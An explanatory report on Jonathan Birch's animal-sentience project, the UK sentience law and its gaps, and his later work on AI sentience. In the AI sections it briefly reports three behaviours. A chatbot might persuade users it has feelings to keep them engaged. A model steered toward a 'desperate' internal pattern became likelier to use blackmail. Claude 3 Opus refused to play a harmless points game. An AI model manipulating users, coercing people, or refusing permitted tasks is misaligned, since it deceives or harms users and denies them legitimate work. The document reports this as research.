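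The Act has only six sections. It requires the government to maintain an Animal Sentience Committee, which may examine any policy of the UK government and publish its view on whether ministers have had "all due regard" to possible harm to animals. A minister must then respond to Parliament within three months, not counting long breaks in its sittings. The committee can recommend changes, but its recommendations must respect religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage.

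Ministers do not have to follow the committee's advice, and Defra states that animal welfare need not take precedence over other considerations. The Act creates no offence of mistreating an animal, so it did not change the legal position of a cook who boils a lobster alive. It also does not cover the policies of the governments in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

Opinions differed on how much such a law could achieve. In *Some Thoughts on the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022*, the legal scholar Joshua Jowitt (2022) called the Act potentially far-reaching and thought it deserved more attention. The Universities Federation for Animal Welfare, a scientific charity, welcomed the Act but, in *The UK has recognised Animal Sentience in Law*, described it as "very far from a panacea", because ministers could still conclude that other factors mattered more.

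### How much credit ASENT deserves

LSE has given the project most of the credit. In its announcement, LSE (2021) attributed the review to ASENT, and its later article *Animal welfare protection for octopuses* credited ASENT with "a change in UK law". Defra's notes mention only LSE Consulting.

Britain would probably have had a sentience law without Birch. The manifesto promise came before the review, and campaigners were pressing the government to keep it. According to Humane Society International, 50 animal organisations had formed an alliance in 2019 to restore the recognition of animal sentience lost through Brexit, and a petition for a sentience bill had gathered more than 100,000 signatures. The review's plausible contribution was the clause that added cephalopods and decapods.

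Even there, another team might have won the contract and recommended the same thing. But a favourable report does not guarantee a change in the law. A European scientific panel supported protecting decapods as a group in 2005, yet the EU's 2010 directive on animals in science left them out. The British government acted on the day it published the review, which is good evidence that the review affected the timing and scope of the amendment.

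ASENT's main contribution was three of the five authors, Birch, Heather Browning and Andrew Crump. The other two were Charlotte Burn of the Royal Veterinary College and Alexandra Schnell of Cambridge. Defra's £33,150 would hardly have paid five researchers for six months, so the ERC grant probably subsidised the work by paying the ASENT researchers' salaries.

The project's own research had much less influence. The eight criteria come from the 1991 list, not from Birch's theory-light approach. The learning tests Birch favoured in that approach appear only in a remark about criterion 7. ASENT's bee experiments were published after the government had changed the Bill.

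The review may have a second effect on the law. In a March 2026 interview, LSE's *Professor Jonathan Birch on Shaping Public Understanding and Policy on Animal Sentience*, Birch noted that the government had announced a ban on boiling lobsters alive and said the review was a large part of the basis for it. He described lobsters thrashing in the water for around two minutes. The review was more careful, citing recent work that found intense nerve activity in boiled animals for between 30 seconds and two and a half minutes, but no such thrashing.

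### The gaps that remained in 2026

Parliament followed only part of the central recommendation. Birch and colleagues had also recommended that cephalopods and decapods count as animals under the Animal Welfare Act 2006, which makes it an offence to cause unnecessary suffering, and that decapods come under the law on animal experiments. Neither change had been made when the Animal Sentience Committee, which the 2022 Act created, compared the definitions of "animal" across British law in its letter of 8 January 2026, *welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of 'animals'*.

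| Law | Octopuses and squid | Crabs and lobsters | Insects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Animal Welfare Act 2006 | No | No | No |
| Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 | Yes | No | No |
| Welfare at the time of killing rules, 2015 | General duty only | General duty only | General duty only |

A British scientist can therefore carry out a painful experiment on a crab without a licence, an ethical review or any required training. The killing rules forbid avoidable suffering in invertebrates, but the committee pointed out that no guidance explains what this means in their case. It called the differences scientifically unjustifiable and asked for the 2022 definition to apply across the main animal welfare laws. It also asked for a clear process for reviewing new evidence, and mentioned the growing discussion about some insects and arachnids.

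Penny Hawkins of the RSPCA, one of the letter's two signatories, had warned early on about the limits of legal recognition, and her warning now looked justified. When the Animal Sentience Committee sent the letter to a parliamentary committee in February, it explained that ministers did not have to respond within three months, as they would to a formal report, because the letter was an opinion.

On 26 November 2026, 126 academics and professionals took up the same points in an open letter to Defra's ministers. They asked for consistent protection for animals that the law already recognises as sentient, and for a transparent way of deciding when evidence should lead to a formal review of other animals. Crump, the former ASENT postdoc, was the first signatory listed. The philosopher Walter Veit (2026) reproduced the letter in *Breaking News* and explained why he had signed.

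The second request matters most for insects, which companies farm for food and animal feed. Ministers can add insects to the 2022 Act, but no standing procedure prompts them to consider it. The signatories cited the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, a 2024 statement, signed by nearly 600 academics, that there is "at least a realistic possibility" of consciousness in insects. Birch helped to launch that declaration, so the two statements are not entirely independent of his work.

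### The precautionary framework

Birch had already proposed a process for such decisions in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), which he calls the project's "most central output". The book also applies this process to brain-injured patients, lab-grown brain tissue and AI.

Experts first decide whether a being is a sentience candidate. A being qualifies if there is evidence of a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if that evidence is rich enough to help people identify risks to the being's welfare and design precautions. The experts can disagree about whether the being is sentient, as long as they agree that the view that it is sentient falls within the range of reasonable disagreement. Birch calls this agreement a scientific "meta-consensus". He counts insects, cephalopods and decapods as candidates. An animal that doesn't qualify, but might after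 further research, can become an "investigation priority", which calls for more research but not yet for precautions.

Once a being is a sentience candidate, policymakers have to consider which precautions would be proportionate to the risks. Birch proposes giving this question to citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected members of the public hear from experts, deliberate and make recommendations. He thinks scientists have no special authority on this question, because the answer depends on how people weigh an animal's possible suffering against jobs, food prices and other human interests.

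The assembly would put four questions to each proposal. Applied to a rule that insect farms must kill their animals quickly, they would run roughly as follows:

1. Is the rule permissible in principle, or does it conflict with the assembly's basic values?
2. Would it reduce the risk of suffering enough?
3. Is it reasonably necessary, or would something less burdensome work as well?
4. Is it consistent with how society treats similar risks to other animals?

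Under the 2017 principle, passing the threshold was enough to bring an animal within protective legislation, whereas under the later framework it only obliges people to discuss precautions, and an assembly might settle on modest ones. This makes it easier to accept insects as candidates without knowing what protecting them would involve, but it also makes their protection less certain.

The philosopher Daniel West argues in *Navigating the edge of sentience without a scientific meta-consensus* (2026) that the framework breaks its own democratic rule. Birch wants the public to authorise every significant moral judgement in policymaking, but the framework requires scientists who are not accountable to the public to make some of them.

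Birch's division of labour answers part of this objection, since the public, not the scientists, would judge which precautions are proportionate. But the scientists also make a partly moral judgement when they call a possibility "irresponsible to ignore". Two scientists could agree that there is a 5% chance that snails are sentient and still disagree about whether it would be irresponsible to ignore that chance. If the scientists rule an animal out at this stage, the assembly never considers it.

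West suggests replacing the meta-consensus with formal expert elicitation, an established way of collecting expert opinions that makes the value judgements in them visible. He offers this as a friendly amendment, and most of Birch's framework could stay in place. For instance, experts might estimate how likely snails are to be sentient, and a citizens' assembly could then decide what likelihood is high enough to warrant precautions.

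## Where does the project sit in Birch's wider research, including his work on AI?

Birch did not work only on animals while ASENT ran, and his other publications from those years show what else occupied him.

### Norms, Covid, brain tissue and medical AI

Birch continued his earlier work on the evolution of social behaviour in two papers from 2021, which proposed that the human capacity to follow norms grew out of skilled toolmaking, where a learner must pick up the right way to do something. In a third paper that year, he examined scientific advice during Britain's initial response to Covid. His CV also lists several blog posts on the pandemic, including one on how to respond to the Omicron variant.

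The Covid paper is relevant to ASENT because it concerns how far scientists should go in recommending policies to a government. Birch returned to that problem in his precautionary framework, which leaves the choice of precautions to citizens' assemblies.

Birch also wrote about uncertain sentience in humans and human tissue. In 2021, he and Heather Browning discussed precautions for brain organoids, which are small pieces of brain tissue grown from human stem cells. In 2024, he asked when an organoid would count as a sentience candidate. He and three co-authors argued in 2022 that clinical decisions using AI must take account of patients' values. A 2024 article discussed how to communicate the uncertainty in medical AI systems when the patient has a disorder of consciousness, for example after a severe brain injury.

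CORDIS's publication list, *Foundations of Animal Sentience*, includes both organoid papers, the 2024 article on medical AI and *The Edge of Sentience*. It omits the papers on norms and Covid and the 2022 article on medical AI. The project therefore extended beyond animals, mainly to other cases where people are unsure whether something can feel, but most of the entries are still about animals. The list doesn't show how much of the grant went into each paper.

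### How AI came in

Neither the grant description nor the aims on LSE's project page mention AI, which came in through the people involved. According to *About Jonathan Birch*, a page on the website for his book *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch belonged to a working group on sentience in AI in 2022-23. In 2023 he co-authored *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, a report led by Patrick Butlin and Robert Long that assessed AI systems against scientific theories of consciousness.

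Two members of the ASENT team had related interests. Martyna Stachaczyk worked at the intersection of neuroscience and AI. Daria Zakharova studied embodiment in AI and in living things, and what it implies about sentience in both.

Birch thought research on animals could help people prepare for AI. In Undark's *The Ethical Puzzle of Sentient AI* (2023), he suggested studying other non-human minds. He took the risk of sentient AI seriously because he didn't know what would happen in the next 10 or 20 years, not because of ChatGPT.

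SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *The edge of sentience in AI* summarises the part of Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* on AI. Birch worries that people might create sentient AI long before they recognise it, and cause suffering on a huge scale. He argues that a lack of evidence for sentience in AI is no reason for complacency, because sentience is even harder to judge in AI than in animals that few scientists have studied.

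### Why a chatbot's behaviour is weak evidence

Unlike a bee that grooms its heated antenna, a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including accounts of what people feel and do when something hurts. Developers then usually train it to answer as a helpful assistant would. If it says it is suffering, it might be suffering, or it might be producing the kind of sentence people write in such a situation.

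Birch calls this the gaming problem. The system doesn't have to intend any deception, because its training can produce the outward signs of sentience without the feelings. Birch and Kristin Andrews made a related point in "What has feelings?", a 2023 essay for *Aeon* from which LSE (2023) published an extract. They argued that a system's attempt to persuade people that it is sentient doesn't show that it is, because persuading them could serve many other objectives. A companion chatbot trained to keep people talking, for instance, might do better if its users believed it had feelings.

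The problem weakens evidence of sentience but isn't evidence against it. A sentient model and a model that merely imitated people could write the same sentence, so we can't tell from the sentence which one wrote it.

### A game with imaginary pain

Birch and colleagues at Google and the LSE looked for a test that would not rely on models' self-reports. Their paper, *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street et al., 2024), adapted the motivational trade-off test, which ASENT had used on bees. Stachaczyk and Zakharova were among the ten authors, and Birch was listed last.

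The researchers told nine language models to choose 1, 2 or 3 for that many points and to aim for the highest score. In one version, choosing 3 would also bring "a momentary feeling of pain", and in the other, choosing 2 would bring a momentary feeling of pleasure. They varied the strength of the feeling, using numbers from 1 to 10 in some prompts and eight verbal levels in others, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" or "exhilarating", and ran each prompt 50 times. When neither pain nor pleasure was involved, every model chose 3 every time.

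They counted a trade-off when a model mostly went for points at low intensities but mostly gave them up once the pain or pleasure passed some threshold. Four of the nine models did this in at least one version:

| Model | Pain, numbers | Pain, words | Pleasure, numbers | Pleasure, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | Yes | Yes, with an anomaly | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
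| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4o mini | No | No | No | Yes |
| The other five | No | No | No | No |

Some of the switches were sharp. Each extra point of threatened pain cut the odds that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose 3 to about 6% of their previous value. Other models made no such trade-off. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain however mild it was and almost always ignored pleasure. Claude 3 Opus often refused to play, in one case because it would not encourage self-harm "even hypothetically". Keeling and colleagues thought safety training probably explained much of this and might be hiding a more graded response.

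Some results suggest that the models didn't understand the scales as people would. Command R+ gave up points to avoid "extremely intense" pain but went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus refused to play about three quarters of the time at "extremely intense" and far less often at "excruciating".

Inferring sentience from trade-offs is already uncertain in animals, and the inference is much weaker for these language models. Gibbons's bees landed on hot feeders, whereas the models were only given a sentence about pain. A trade-off in an animal can also show that its brain combines information from different senses, but the models were combining pieces of text.

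The game avoids self-report but doesn't fully avoid the gaming problem. Human writing is full of people who put up with a little pain for a reward but refuse a lot of it, so a good imitator would make such trade-offs too. Keeling and colleagues acknowledged this possibility. They concluded that some models represent how strongly pain and pleasure motivate people, but left open whether those representations motivate the models themselves and whether the models feel anything. In Birch's terms, they judged language models to be investigation priorities but not sentience candidates.

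### What later studies added

Other researchers have tried to fill the gaps. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) extended the game to rewards and penalties that don't use the words "pain" and "pleasure", because a model might rely on the everyday meaning of those words or simply compare intensity levels. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) tested a version of the game on one small model, Gemma-2-9B-it, and examined where information about pain and pleasure appears inside it and whether that information affects its choices. Keeling and colleagues had hoped for this kind of work, which could play a role a little like that of brain evidence in animals.

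Looking inside a model does not remove the difficulty, though. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, reviewed three more recent studies of states that might function like pleasure and pain in language models, whether or not the models feel them. In one of these studies, researchers at Anthropic found internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponded to emotion concepts. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model more likely to use blackmail. But the model used the same patterns to represent its own emotions and those of users and fictional characters. Williams concluded that current tests don't adequately separate pleasure and pain from preferences, value judgements and role-play.

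### Birch's "centrist" position

Birch felt that none of the papers he had co-authored on AI quite captured his own view. He set it out in a 2025 preprint, *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto*, partly because he thought people on both sides of the debate were becoming entrenched and had begun to mock each other. He also saw a political problem coming, noting in an interview, *What if AI becomes conscious?* (2025), that more and more people were forming social relationships with AI systems and that calls to give those systems legal protection as persons might come soon.

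Birch's most recent statement on AI sentience dates from April 2026. The Jeremy Coller Centre for Animal Sentience, which he now directs, summarised it in *Jonathan Birch interviews with Ed Winters (Earthling Ed)* (2026). He recommends staying open-minded about sentience in future AI without being misled by the "character" a system presents, since these systems mimic the signs people use to judge sentience.

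This is close to what Birch said in 2023. He still thinks a chatbot's friendly persona is a poor guide to whether the system has any conscious experience, and he still does not rule out sentience in later systems.

### Tim Crane's objections

Birch (2025) summarised the book's argument in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, and the journal *Animal Sentience* then invited discussion of the book. By 1 December 2026 the journal had published 21 commentaries, at least five of them about AI. Lori Marino's is titled "AI is not the kind of thing that can ever be sentient". Mads J. Hansen and Christoffer Lundbak Olesen wrote another, and Hansen is probably the Mads Hansen whom LSE lists among ASENT's people.

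The philosopher Tim Crane agrees with Birch that today's language models are not sentience candidates. But Crane (2026), in *Could 'real existing AI' be sentient?*, rejects all three of the reasons he finds in Birch for taking future AI sentience seriously, and makes three complaints:

1. Birch doesn't separate the general idea of an artificial mind from AI that works by computation, which is the only kind that exists. Someone might one day build a mind out of living cells, for example, but that would not show that a computer program could be one.
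2. He doesn't distinguish adequately between a simulation and a copy. A computer model of a storm can be accurate in every detail without making anything wet, and a computer model of a brain might likewise lack feelings.
3. He appeals to computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is enough for a mind. Crane considers this question-begging, because whether computation is enough is the very point in dispute.

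The second complaint depends partly on the third. If functionalism is true, a program that performs the same computations as a brain copies it in every way that matters for the mind. Otherwise, the program may only simulate the brain.

Birch's framework requires only a realistic possibility of sentience, and many philosophers and scientists take functionalism seriously. Crane's third complaint would be decisive against an attempt to prove that AI will be sentient, but to defeat Birch's argument he would have to show that functionalism is not even a reasonable view. This reply is weaker against Crane's first complaint, where he asks Birch to say which kinds of machine the risk applies to. On 1 December, the journal's list of commentaries included no reply from Birch.

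### Grants for insects, and two with no stated purpose

Most of the money Birch has raised since ASENT began is for research on animals. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, awarded up to $1 million for 2023-26 for a project on "key evidence gaps in the science of insect sentience", with payment depending on periodic reviews. Queen Mary University of London holds the grant, which is worth more than fifty times the university's share of the ASENT budget, so the bee research can rely less on the existing resources of Chittka's laboratory.

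Birch's CV also lists two smaller grants from 2024, about £80,000 from Google Research and about $115,000 from The Navigation Fund, an American philanthropic foundation. It doesn't give a purpose for either. Four of the language-model study's authors worked for Google or Google DeepMind, so the Google grant may have supported that work. But the study's acknowledgements list only individuals, including Matilda Gibbons, who had run the bee experiments.

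### The Jeremy Coller Centre

The main successor to ASENT is the Jeremy Coller Centre for Animal Sentience, which the LSE announced in March 2025 and opened that autumn. Its funding comes from the foundation of Jeremy Coller, a British private-equity investor who campaigns against factory farming. The centre describes itself on its staff page, *People*, as building on ASENT, but it is a different kind of organisation.

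| | ASENT | Jeremy Coller Centre |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | €1.5 million from the ERC | £4 million from the Jeremy Coller Foundation |
| Place at the LSE | Centre for Philosophy of Natural and Social Science | Department of Philosophy, Logic and Scientific Method |
| Main aims | A framework for understanding sentience, ways to test for it, and its links to welfare and ethics | Guidance for policymakers, support for animal charities, and good practice for AI that affects animals |
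| Researchers | Mainly philosophers and biologists | Mainly people studying attitudes and behaviour |

The centre's funding is about three times ASENT's, and its purpose is more practical. Three of its researchers, including the economic psychologist Frédéric Basso, work on changing attitudes and behaviour. Eva Read, who began a doctorate under ASENT, works on invertebrate sentience. The staff page lists no laboratory scientists, so the separate insect grant at Queen Mary is more important for new experiments.

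AI is one of the centre's priority areas, and its work there concerns how AI affects animals. Birch's LSE staff profile, *Professor Jonathan Birch*, gives the aim as making sure that people who develop ethical standards for AI don't overlook animals' needs. In 2024 Birch and Virginie Simoneau-Gilbert wrote an *Aeon* essay on the dangers of AI-assisted farming, and in the April 2026 interview he warned that AI could worsen conditions for farmed animals. He wants standards in place before harmful practices become hard to change.

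Birch has also continued to write about animals. In June 2026, he replied to critics of his article "Ethics for a large sentient world" in *Author reply* (Birch, 2026), defending an approach to animal ethics that draws on Gandhi. He argued that giving robust rights to individual insects is untenable and that people should look harder at other options.

The Jeremy Coller Centre for Animal Sentience sets the same limit on AI topics in its first call for conference papers. The centre will hold the conference in London on 17 and 18 May 2027, with Nicky Clayton, Peter Singer and Cass Sunstein as keynote speakers. Other things being equal, the organisers will favour proposals with a substantial connection to AI, such as studies that use it to understand animal minds or examine its effects on other species. They will not accept papers purely about whether AI itself could be sentient.
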